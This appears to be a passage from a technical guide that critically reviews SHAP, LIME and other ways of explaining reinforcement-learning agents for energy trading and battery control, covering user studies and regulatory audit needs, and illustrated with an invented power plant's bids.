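Exact SVERL calculations consider every coalition and average over every situation, so they are practical only for small problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces these calculations with two neural networks. The first learns the coalition values, and the second learns the shares. After training, the second network explains any decision in a single run.

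They checked the accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 situations. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the coalition values and the outcome shares. Taking the square root, that still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would be large next to behaviour shares like the 0.25 in the road-sign example.

They also trained the networks on versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion situations. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second needed 0.7 to 0.8 million, so the number of inputs made little difference. That is encouraging for an agent like the simulated power plant, which has 38 inputs. But these runs cover only behaviour, not outcomes, and nobody can compute the exact shares to check the results. Because the second network learns to match the first,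 its training error can be low even when both are wrong.

A shortcut removes the first network. Whenever training requires a coalition value, the software picks one matching situation at random and uses the agent's action there. The individual values are very noisy, but the noise averages out. In the small game, the shortcut halved total training time and worked as well as training on exact coalition values.

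Some bidding agents keep learning while they trade, so their explanations need updating too. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the explanation's errors jumped when the agent improved quickly. Ten or 50 updates kept the errors fairly low, so the explanation could need many more training steps than the agent.

Prices are continuous, so an agent may never observe exactly the same prices twice. This is the main obstacle for trading, because it makes it hard to learn which situations match a partial set of inputs. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge this difficulty and that user studies are needed to establish whether the explanations help anyone.

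### Is SHAP unsuitable for learned agents?

Butt, Huang and colleagues rejected SHAP for reinforcement learning altogether in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (June 2026). They trained agents to control the battery of an office building at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They argue, without testing the claim, that SHAP's attributions are unstable because a policy depends on sequences of situations and actions rather than on independent contributions from the inputs.

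At any one moment, a trained policy is an ordinary function. Suppose an invented battery sets its charging current in amperes by the rule

current = 0.5 × (50 − charge) + 100 × (forecast − price),

with the charge in percent and the price and forecast in euros per kilowatt-hour. The charge is 30 percent, the price is €0.25 and the forecast is €0.35, so the current is 20 amperes. If the averages are 50 percent, €0.30 and €0.30, the charge gets 10 amperes and the price and forecast get 5 each. It makes no difference whether the battery reached 30 percent by selling all morning or by standing idle since yesterday. With the same background data and every coalition evaluated, SHAP gives the same shares every time.

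Sequences of actions do affect the background data. If the agent usually kept its battery at 30 percent, the average charge would be 30 percent, and the charge's share in this example would drop to zero. Retraining can therefore change the shares by changing which situations the agent visits, even if its response to this one stays the same. Saving the background data and reusing it after retraining prevents this.

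The objection is sound for long-run claims. A share of 5 amperes for the forecast doesn't show how much the forecast adds to the day's profit, which depends on everything the battery does afterwards. SHAP can also be unstable for reasons described in earlier sections, such as sampling noise and correlated inputs, but these apply to forecasting models too. To find out whether reinforcement learning makes SHAP less stable, Butt and colleagues could have explained each of 100 saved decisions with ten random seeds, and done the same for a forecasting model with as many inputs.

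### A decision tree and a missing input

Butt and colleagues used two other methods. First, they trained a small decision tree to imitate their best agent, which had learned with the A2C algorithm. They sorted the agent's actions into charging, discharging and idling, and limited the tree to five levels of questions. The tree is easy to read. Its first rule is to discharge the battery if its charge is above 90 percent.

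Butt and colleagues then let the tree run the battery on the test data. It earned €29 more than the existing controller, while the agent had earned €568 more. Some of the loss is probably due to the tree's three coarse actions, since the agent can choose any current from −60 to +60 amperes. But a tree that keeps only 5 percent of the profit has left out most of what made the agent good. They acknowledge that the tree can't replace the agent, but suggest it could replace the existing controller. That is a sensible use, because the tree's rules would then be the actual policy rather than an approximate explanation of another one.

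Second, they trained new agents, each without one of the inputs. These are the test scores for A2C and for PPO, another widely used algorithm.

| Input removed | A2C (€) | PPO (€) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 568 | 223 |
| battery charge | −294 | −368 |
| solar generation | 357 | 62 |
| current demand | 591 | 436 |
| current price | 31 | 310 |
| demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
| price forecast | 332 | 212 |
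| humidity | 33 | 342 |

Butt and colleagues conclude that the price is a key input for both algorithms, but the PPO agent earned more without it. Removing humidity reduced the A2C agent's earnings by €536, about as much as removing the price did, yet it increased the PPO agent's earnings. There is no obvious economic reason why information about humidity would help one battery and hurt another in the same building.

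Chance in training is a more likely explanation. The study reports one score for each combination, and several training runs with different seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. The results for the battery's charge are the most believable, because both algorithms did far worse without it and a battery controller obviously needs to know it.

Retraining tests new agents, as with the Polygon agent's auction history, so it can't explain why the original agent charged at three o'clock yesterday. It also looks much less stable than the SHAP attributions it is meant to replace.

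### SHAP and LIME on a village microgrid

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat applied both SHAP and LIME to a similar agent in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* (February 2026), four months before the Karlsruhe study. The agent controls a simulated microgrid, a small local power system, for a cyclone-prone coastal village in India. It makes no bids, but its decisions about when to charge and discharge are like those of an agent that trades with a battery.

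Every hour the agent observes the battery's charge, three kinds of demand, renewable generation and net energy (generation minus demand). It also observes these values for the previous four hours, which makes 30 inputs. Its five outputs are a charging command, a discharging command and three weights that divide the available power among essential, business and agricultural users.

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat used KernelSHAP on a sample of 5,000 observations to explain the agent's overall behaviour, covering the critic and each of the five outputs. They used LIME to explain three single decisions, one hour each of charging, discharging and idling, with 10,000 made-up cases per explanation. In the SHAP results, current net energy and renewable generation influenced charging most. High business demand made the agent less likely to discharge, possibly to save energy for essential users.

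SHAP ranked the battery's charge, business demand and renewable generation as the critic's most important inputs. The paper goes too far in taking this ranking to show what shapes the agent's decisions, because the critic only estimates future reward and the agent acts without it after training. In SVERL's terms, these are prediction shares, and the noughts and crosses example showed how little such shares can reveal about what a player needs to know.

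The inputs also overlap, so KernelSHAP and LIME can test arithmetically impossible cases, such as 80 kilowatts of generation and 50 of total demand with a net energy of −20.

Overlap may also explain an odd result for the critic. A high charge now raises its estimate, but a high charge four hours ago lowers it. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat suggest this could reflect a battery that stood unused, but a critic that gave higher estimates when the charge was rising would produce the same result. Engineers could avoid interpreting such opposite signs by treating the five hourly readings of each quantity as one input.

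The outputs raise the same difficulty as the €10 threshold at the start of this section. The simulator never charges and discharges the battery at once, so in an hour when the battery charges, an explanation of the discharging command describes a number that has no effect. The three weights enter a formula that depends only on the differences between them. If an input raises all three by 0.5, SHAP gives it a share of 0.5 in each, although every user receives the same power as before. To avoid this, an engineer can apply SHAP and LIME to the kilowatts that the battery and the users receive after the simulator has applied its rules.

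Computing long-run effects is also feasible here. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat ran 4,000 nine-day simulations on a laptop in about 20 minutes, or 0.3 seconds each. Grouping the readings by quantity leaves six inputs, which form 64 coalitions. Computing outcome shares for a single hour would take about 20 seconds with one simulation per coalition, or about half an hour with 100.

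## What engineers and data scientists do with explanations

Energy engineers look after buildings and their technical services, and weigh the occupants' comfort against cost. Researchers who studied what these engineers need from an AI system's explanations reported in 2022 that even within this one profession, people needed different explanations at different steps of their work.

The researchers had expected that an engineer would have to trust an explanation before understanding it, and understand it before acting on it. Their results didn't fit that order, and the researchers now suggest that people trust an explanation because they can understand it and act on it. If that is right, a firm can't get its engineers to trust an unhelpful SHAP chart by assuring them that the method is sound.

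*Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* (2024) tested five types of explanation on 23 people at a mid-sized German energy company. Decision trees and charts of feature importance improved their understanding of the company's forecasts, while written explanations tended to confuse them. The study acknowledges that results may differ at other companies. *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024) describes an energy survey in which operational managers also tended to prefer visual and simple mathematical explanations. The survey found counterfactual explanations useful for working through scenarios.

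*Intelligent Decision Support for Energy Management* (2023) surveyed 20 energy specialists and proposes grouping users by how much they know about AI and how easy they find the system, then giving each group a suitable depth of explanation. This helps with jargon, but it assumes each person's needs stay the same. An engineer who has just received an alarm about a €95 bid needs to know whether to stop the agent, but the next morning may want to know which input caused the bid.

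Data scientists' needs vary too. *Gamut* (2019) gave professional data scientists an interactive tool for exploring models and studied how they used it. The participants had different reasons for interpreting a model, and they adapted their explanations to the audience, often giving up some completeness for simplicity.

### Misreading the charts

*Gamut* concerned what data scientists want from explanations, while *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined whether they use them correctly. Its researchers interviewed six people to identify common problems in machine-learning work, observed 11 data scientists trying to find such problems with two interpretability tools, and then surveyed 197 data scientists. The tools were the SHAP package and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input so that a reader can inspect every curve.

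The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, as Jude (2020) notes in a summary of the paper, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. With the invented plant's €70 bid, for example, a hurried reader may easily mistake the scarcity flag's €20 share for the effect of switching the flag off.

Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't reveal such errors. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts rated LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that finds signs of poor design decisions in software projects. SHAP scored 3.5 for informativeness and LIME 3.3, while LIME scored 3.7 for confidence and SHAP 3.5. Each gap of 0.2 amounts to two rating points across the ten experts, so neither method was clearly better. One expert found the SHAP plot much more confusing for someone without machine-learning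 expertise, but thought the text SHAP highlighted gave better insight into the model.

### Can people predict the model or find its faults?

More recent experiments give people a task with a right answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 online participants curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve had a highlighted stretch that was meant to show which part the AI had used. The researchers had written the rule themselves, so that a peak in the relevant stretch meant class A and a valley meant class B. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without it.

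The researchers shifted the highlighting for some groups, so that it only partly covered the relevant stretch. Guessing would give 50 percent correct predictions.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants predicted much better when the highlighting was fully correct than when it overlapped 70 percent with the correct highlighting. The results were inconclusive on whether 85 percent was worse than 100 percent, and lowering the overlap from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference. Making an explanation method slightly more faithful may therefore not help the people who read its explanations.

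Even with fully correct highlighting, many participants were close to guessing, and fewer than a third of that group could name what the AI was looking for. The highlighting only showed them where to look. A SHAP share gives more information, because it has a sign and a size, but a share of €12.50 for the price forecast still doesn't show that the forecast matters only in scarce hours. Engineers might do better than the participants, because they know far more about power prices than the participants knew about random curves. But they might also fill in what's missing with a plausible story, such as the one ASSUME's tutorial offers for its seven-hour forecast.

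Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlighting. A firm that surveys its engineers about the explanations they use could therefore fail to notice that the explanations are wrong.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a task closer to debugging a learned agent. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred online participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and had to pick the agent's goal from the four.

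| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The highlighted image is an attribution, although neither SHAP nor LIME produced it. Participants who saw it did no better than guessing at identifying the agent's goal, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. For the agent that tried to lose a life, the most common answer was that it was eating dots. Participants were also overconfident, and when they had the written description of the next action, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

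The participants had to identify a goal, so this doesn't show that attributions are useless for finding a faulty input. An agent pursues a goal over many actions, and an attribution concerns only one of them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people might have to go through hundreds of such explanations and could still struggle to work out the agent's wider reasoning. Similarly, if a power plant may be exploiting market power, an engineer would probably learn more from a week of its bids, costs and market prices than from the shares for any single hour.

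However, an engineer can't watch everything an agent has done and needs a way to find the relevant parts. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that searches recordings of an agent's behaviour. For a simulated car, a user can ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, then narrow the search to clips in which the car stays behind another car throughout. The menus for this simulation allow 30,000 different queries.

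In a debugging task, participants with some knowledge of AI did better with this system than with a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. They used it to form and test their own hypotheses about the agent. For a bidding agent, the equivalent would be searching the bid log for every hour in which the plant bid over €90 when the forecast price was below its cost. This search needs no explanation method, and it helps engineers judge whether an odd bid will happen again.

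### Turning shares into sentences

Language models can turn a SHAP chart into a paragraph that people can read without training. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts improve decisions. They used a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use from nine inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short explanations from its SHAP values, and the same two models then took the place of human readers. The results therefore show how two language models, both now old, respond to text.

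In every task, the readers also had the inputs and SHAP values.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast responds to a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error in a new week after five worked examples, with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
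| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is too large to explain by chance. To create the unreliable forecasts, the researchers corrupted the past consumption data, making the values too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The texts described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong. They made readers less suspicious of both good and bad forecasts, which is harmful only when the data are faulty.

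Lukassen and colleagues also gave the readers texts that belonged to a different week. The readers' confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.90 on a five-point scale with the wrong text and to 3.95 with the right one, so most of the increase seems to come from having a text at all. The researchers suggest showing warnings about unusual inputs separately, before the text.

In *XForecast* (2024), people drew forecasts for 20 data series, first without a written explanation and then with one. Explanations that automated tests had classed as useful improved the forecasts by 5 percent, while those classed as not useful made them 11 percent worse. The researchers had selected clear examples of both kinds, so these figures don't show the effect of an average explanation.

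Portelli's master's dissertation at the University of Malta, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (2026), used charts and text to explain agents that traded the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. Twelve novices with some background in finance looked at seven charts, including SHAP values over time and a decision tree, each followed by a matching text from a language model. They rated the explanations 4.08 out of 5 on average for clarity and 3.75 for trust. When asked about individual explanations, they were more cautious about relying on them for real trades (3.13).

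Eleven of the 12 said they would want both chart and text in a trading assistant, and the twelfth wanted only text. Their preferences depended on the content. Nine preferred both for the SHAP values over time, but eight preferred the decision tree on its own.

This seems to conflict with the German study, in which text tended to confuse people. But the Malta participants always saw the chart first, so the text only had to clarify what they had already seen. They also rated the explanations without using them to solve a problem, so the study can't show whether the text improved their understanding or only their impression of it. Engineers may also react differently from novices.

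Portelli also checked how often the texts mentioned market indicators that were not in the data for the decision. These made up 0.8 to 43.5 percent of mentions, depending on the combination of model and prompt. The check relies on a word list, so it can misclassify a mention, and it doesn't test whether the numbers are right. A firm can avoid the problem for routine bids by filling in fixed sentences with numbers from its log.

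### Overall, by pattern and case by case

Engineers also choose how many decisions an explanation should cover. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, the study of a learned controller for air compressors, uses SHAP at three levels. A bar chart ranks the inputs over many decisions, a scatter plot shows how an input's contribution varies with the input's value, and a waterfall chart adds up the contributions for a single decision.

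Comparing the different charts can help a reader avoid some mistakes. For the invented plant, a bar chart might rank the price forecast low because supply isn't scarce in most hours. A scatter plot would show two groups of points, one with shares near zero and one with shares that rise with the forecast. The reader could then see that the €70 bid in the waterfall chart belongs to the second group.

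Besides using SHAP, the researchers held the air pressure at one of five values, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded what the controller did. At lower pressures it increased output as demand rose, and with several compressors the output jumped when another machine started. An engineer can read these curves without knowing about Shapley values, and the curves include extreme conditions that the controller may rarely meet in operation.

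They also applied SHAP to a controller trained for only five rounds. SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor first, ahead of the air pressure, which ranks first in the fully trained version. They conclude that explanations are informative only once an agent performs reasonably well. But SHAP may have described the bad controller correctly, in which case the strange ranking was a useful warning about the controller. Engineers could not depend on such a warning, though, because SHAP ranked the same compressor's level above the next demand forecast even in the trained controller.

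The researchers in this study explained the sum of the controller's outputs, so an input that shifted work from one compressor to another would get a share near zero. Doing the same for a bidding agent would be risky. If a plant submits an inflexible and a flexible bid, an explanation of the sum could miss an input that raised one price by €10 and lowered the other by €10.

### Matching the explanation to the task

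The table suggests where to start for five common tasks.

| Task | What the engineer has to decide | Start with | Role of SHAP or LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Where is the fault? | Searches of the bid log, and input values checked at their source | A list of inputs to vary first |
| Acceptance testing | Does the policy respond sensibly over its whole range? | Sweeps of single inputs and of groups that move together | Scatter plots that reveal interactions |
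| Live operation | Should the agent keep running? | Warnings about unusual inputs, limits, and one or two counterfactual bids | At most a short list of the main inputs |
| Incident review | Why did the agent make this bid, and could it happen again? | A replay with the saved policy and inputs, then counterfactual runs | Shares measured against a reference that fits the question |
| Audit | Can the firm document its system, tests and controls? | Policy versions, limits, test results and logs | Supporting material, with all settings saved |

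Only some of these suggestions have experimental support. The search of past behaviour comes from Amitai and colleagues' debugging study, and the separate warnings for live operation follow from the results of Lukassen and colleagues. The others follow from what each method calculates. No experiment described here measured how many engineers could find a known fault in a bidding agent using SHAP or LIME.

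In an acceptance test for the invented plant, the engineer could hold the marginal cost at €40, turn the scarcity flag on, and raise the price forecast from €0 to €150. The bid should stay at €40 until the forecast reaches €40, then rise by 50 cents for each further euro of forecast, reaching €95. With the flag off, it should stay at €40 throughout. Nobody knows a learned policy's exact curve in advance, but the engineer can still require, for instance, that the plant never bids below its cost and that a higher forecast never lowers the bid.

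### What an auditor can ask for

Article 5a of REMIT, the EU's regulation against market abuse in wholesale energy, covers algorithmic trading. It was added in the 2024 revision and is the source of the duties on testing, monitoring and order controls mentioned at the start. It also requires a firm to keep its trading within suitable limits, prepare for system failures, and notify both its national regulator and ACER that it trades by algorithm.

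The national regulator can ask the firm for a description of its strategies, its trading parameters, its main compliance and risk controls, and details of its tests. The firm must keep records good enough for the regulator to check its compliance. The article doesn't mention SHAP or LIME or require an explanation for each bid.

For a learned policy, the strategy is the hardest item to describe. A ranking of inputs by their average shares would describe it poorly, since two plants with the same ranking can bid very differently. Sweeps like those in the compressor study describe the policy's behaviour more directly. The firm can also include the reward used in training, which defines what the agent was trained to achieve.

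In a dispute about market power, comparing the agent's bids with bids at marginal cost gives better evidence than attributions do, for the reasons given in the simulated power plant example. Engineers can run either analysis months later only if the firm has saved the policy, the inputs and the background cases.

### One page for the €70 bid

An engineer reviewing a single bid needs some of this information on one page. The example below is for the invented plant, and its version number, times and limits are also invented.

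| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bid | €70 per megawatt-hour, for delivery from 18:00 to 19:00 |
| Policy | Version 3.2, the same file that made the bid |
| Warnings | None; all inputs are within the range of the training data |
| Limits in force | Lowest bid €0, highest bid €100; neither affected this bid |
| Inputs | Marginal cost €40 (updated 06:00); price forecast €100 (updated 17:40); scarcity flag on (updated 17:45) |
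| Counterfactual runs, one change at a time | Scarcity off: €40. Forecast €90: €65. Cost €50: €75. |
| Reference | A quiet hour with a cost of €30, a forecast of €50 and scarcity off; the plant bids €30 |
| Shares of the €40 difference | Scarcity €20.00, forecast €12.50, cost €7.50 |
| Spread of the shares | None in ten runs, because each run covered all eight coalitions |
| Shares against a scarce hour (reference bid €40) | Forecast €25, cost €5, scarcity €0 |
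| Not covered | Whether the inputs were correct, why the forecast was €100, what rivals bid, and whether €70 was a profitable bid |

The warnings and limits come near the top because an engineer may need to act on them before reading further. If the policy's output was a bid of €130 and the limit reduced it to €100, the page should show both numbers, since SHAP on the policy would explain the €130.

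The counterfactual runs come before the shares because they are harder to misread. They show what the plant would have bid, so readers can understand them without knowing how Shapley values work. The second set of shares, measured against a different reference, is meant to keep readers from treating the first set as the only correct answer.

The spread is zero only because three inputs are few enough for an exact calculation. If the software had instead averaged ten random orders of the inputs, without their reverses, the forecast's share would typically have been off by about €4, and the forecast would have ranked above scarcity in about one run in six. A page for an agent with 38 inputs should therefore give each share with its range over repeated runs, and group inputs that the runs can't reliably rank.

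The update times can be the most important entries, because they may be the only sign that a feed is stuck. Suppose the correct forecast was €60, so the plant should have bid €50, but the feed was stuck at yesterday's €100. Every share and every counterfactual run on the page would be the same as if the €100 were correct, and the range check would find nothing unusual.

A firm can test such a page before relying on it. It could plant faults, such as a frozen forecast or a cost in the wrong currency, in half of a set of bids and ask engineers to find the faulty ones. One group would see the full page and the other the same page without the shares. The sound bids matter as much as the faulty ones, because a reader who trusts everything gets all of the sound ones right, as the language models in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment nearly did.

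Such a test needs roughly 90 answers per group to distinguish a success rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent, so each engineer in a team of ten, split into two equal groups, would have to judge about 18 bids. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number of answers needed.

### Replacing the agent with a readable policy

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if engineers could read the policy itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when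 the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as a bidding agent's costs and price forecasts.

The invented plant supports her case. Its rule fits on one line:

bid = c + 0.5 × max(0, p − c) × s.

An engineer who has this line can work out every counterfactual on the page by hand. The line also shows that the forecast matters only in scarce hours, which the SHAP shares don't show. The shares aren't meant to reproduce the rule, so they aren't wrong in Rudin's sense, but they are a poor substitute for it.

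It is less clear that a readable policy can replace a learned one. Portelli reduced each day's trades to buy, hold or sell, then fitted small decision trees to four trading agents. The trees matched the agents on 49 to 58 percent of days. One tree matched its agent on 57 percent of days, but always answering "sell" would have matched that agent on 45 percent. In the Karlsruhe office building, a small tree that imitated the battery agent kept only about 5 percent of the agent's extra earnings.

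These trees were imitations, though, and Rudin proposes building the readable model in the first place. A tree trained for profit from the start might find a simpler strategy that earns as much. Portelli mentions other researchers who design readable policies meant to keep most of an agent's performance. According to the compressor study, readable stand-ins may work well only in conditions common in the training data, but engineers often have to explain bids made in rare ones.

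A readable policy doesn't guarantee that people will read it carefully either. The data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* over-trusted the tools they used, one of which was a GAM, an interpretable model. A plain GAM would also be the wrong choice for the invented plant, because it adds up a separate effect for each input and can't express that the forecast matters only when the scarcity flag is on. It would need an extra term for that pair of inputs.

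An operator who already runs a learned agent has a more practical reason to explain it, even if a readable policy could replace it. The agent may have come from a supplier, and the firm has tested it and registered its use with the regulator. Developing a replacement takes time, and someone has to explain the current agent's bids in the meantime. Even after the switch, a question about last month's €95 bid concerns the old policy, so engineers can't answer it by reading the new one.

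The operator can still get some of the benefit by running a readable rule alongside the agent. The rule represents what the engineers consider a reasonable bid, such as cost plus half the expected margin in scarce hours. It doesn't have to imitate the agent or place any bids. Whenever the agent's bid differs from the rule's figure by more than, say, €15, the system alerts an engineer, who can investigate with counterfactual runs. If alerts are rare and the agent earns little more than the rule would have, the firm has a good reason to use the rule to bid instead.
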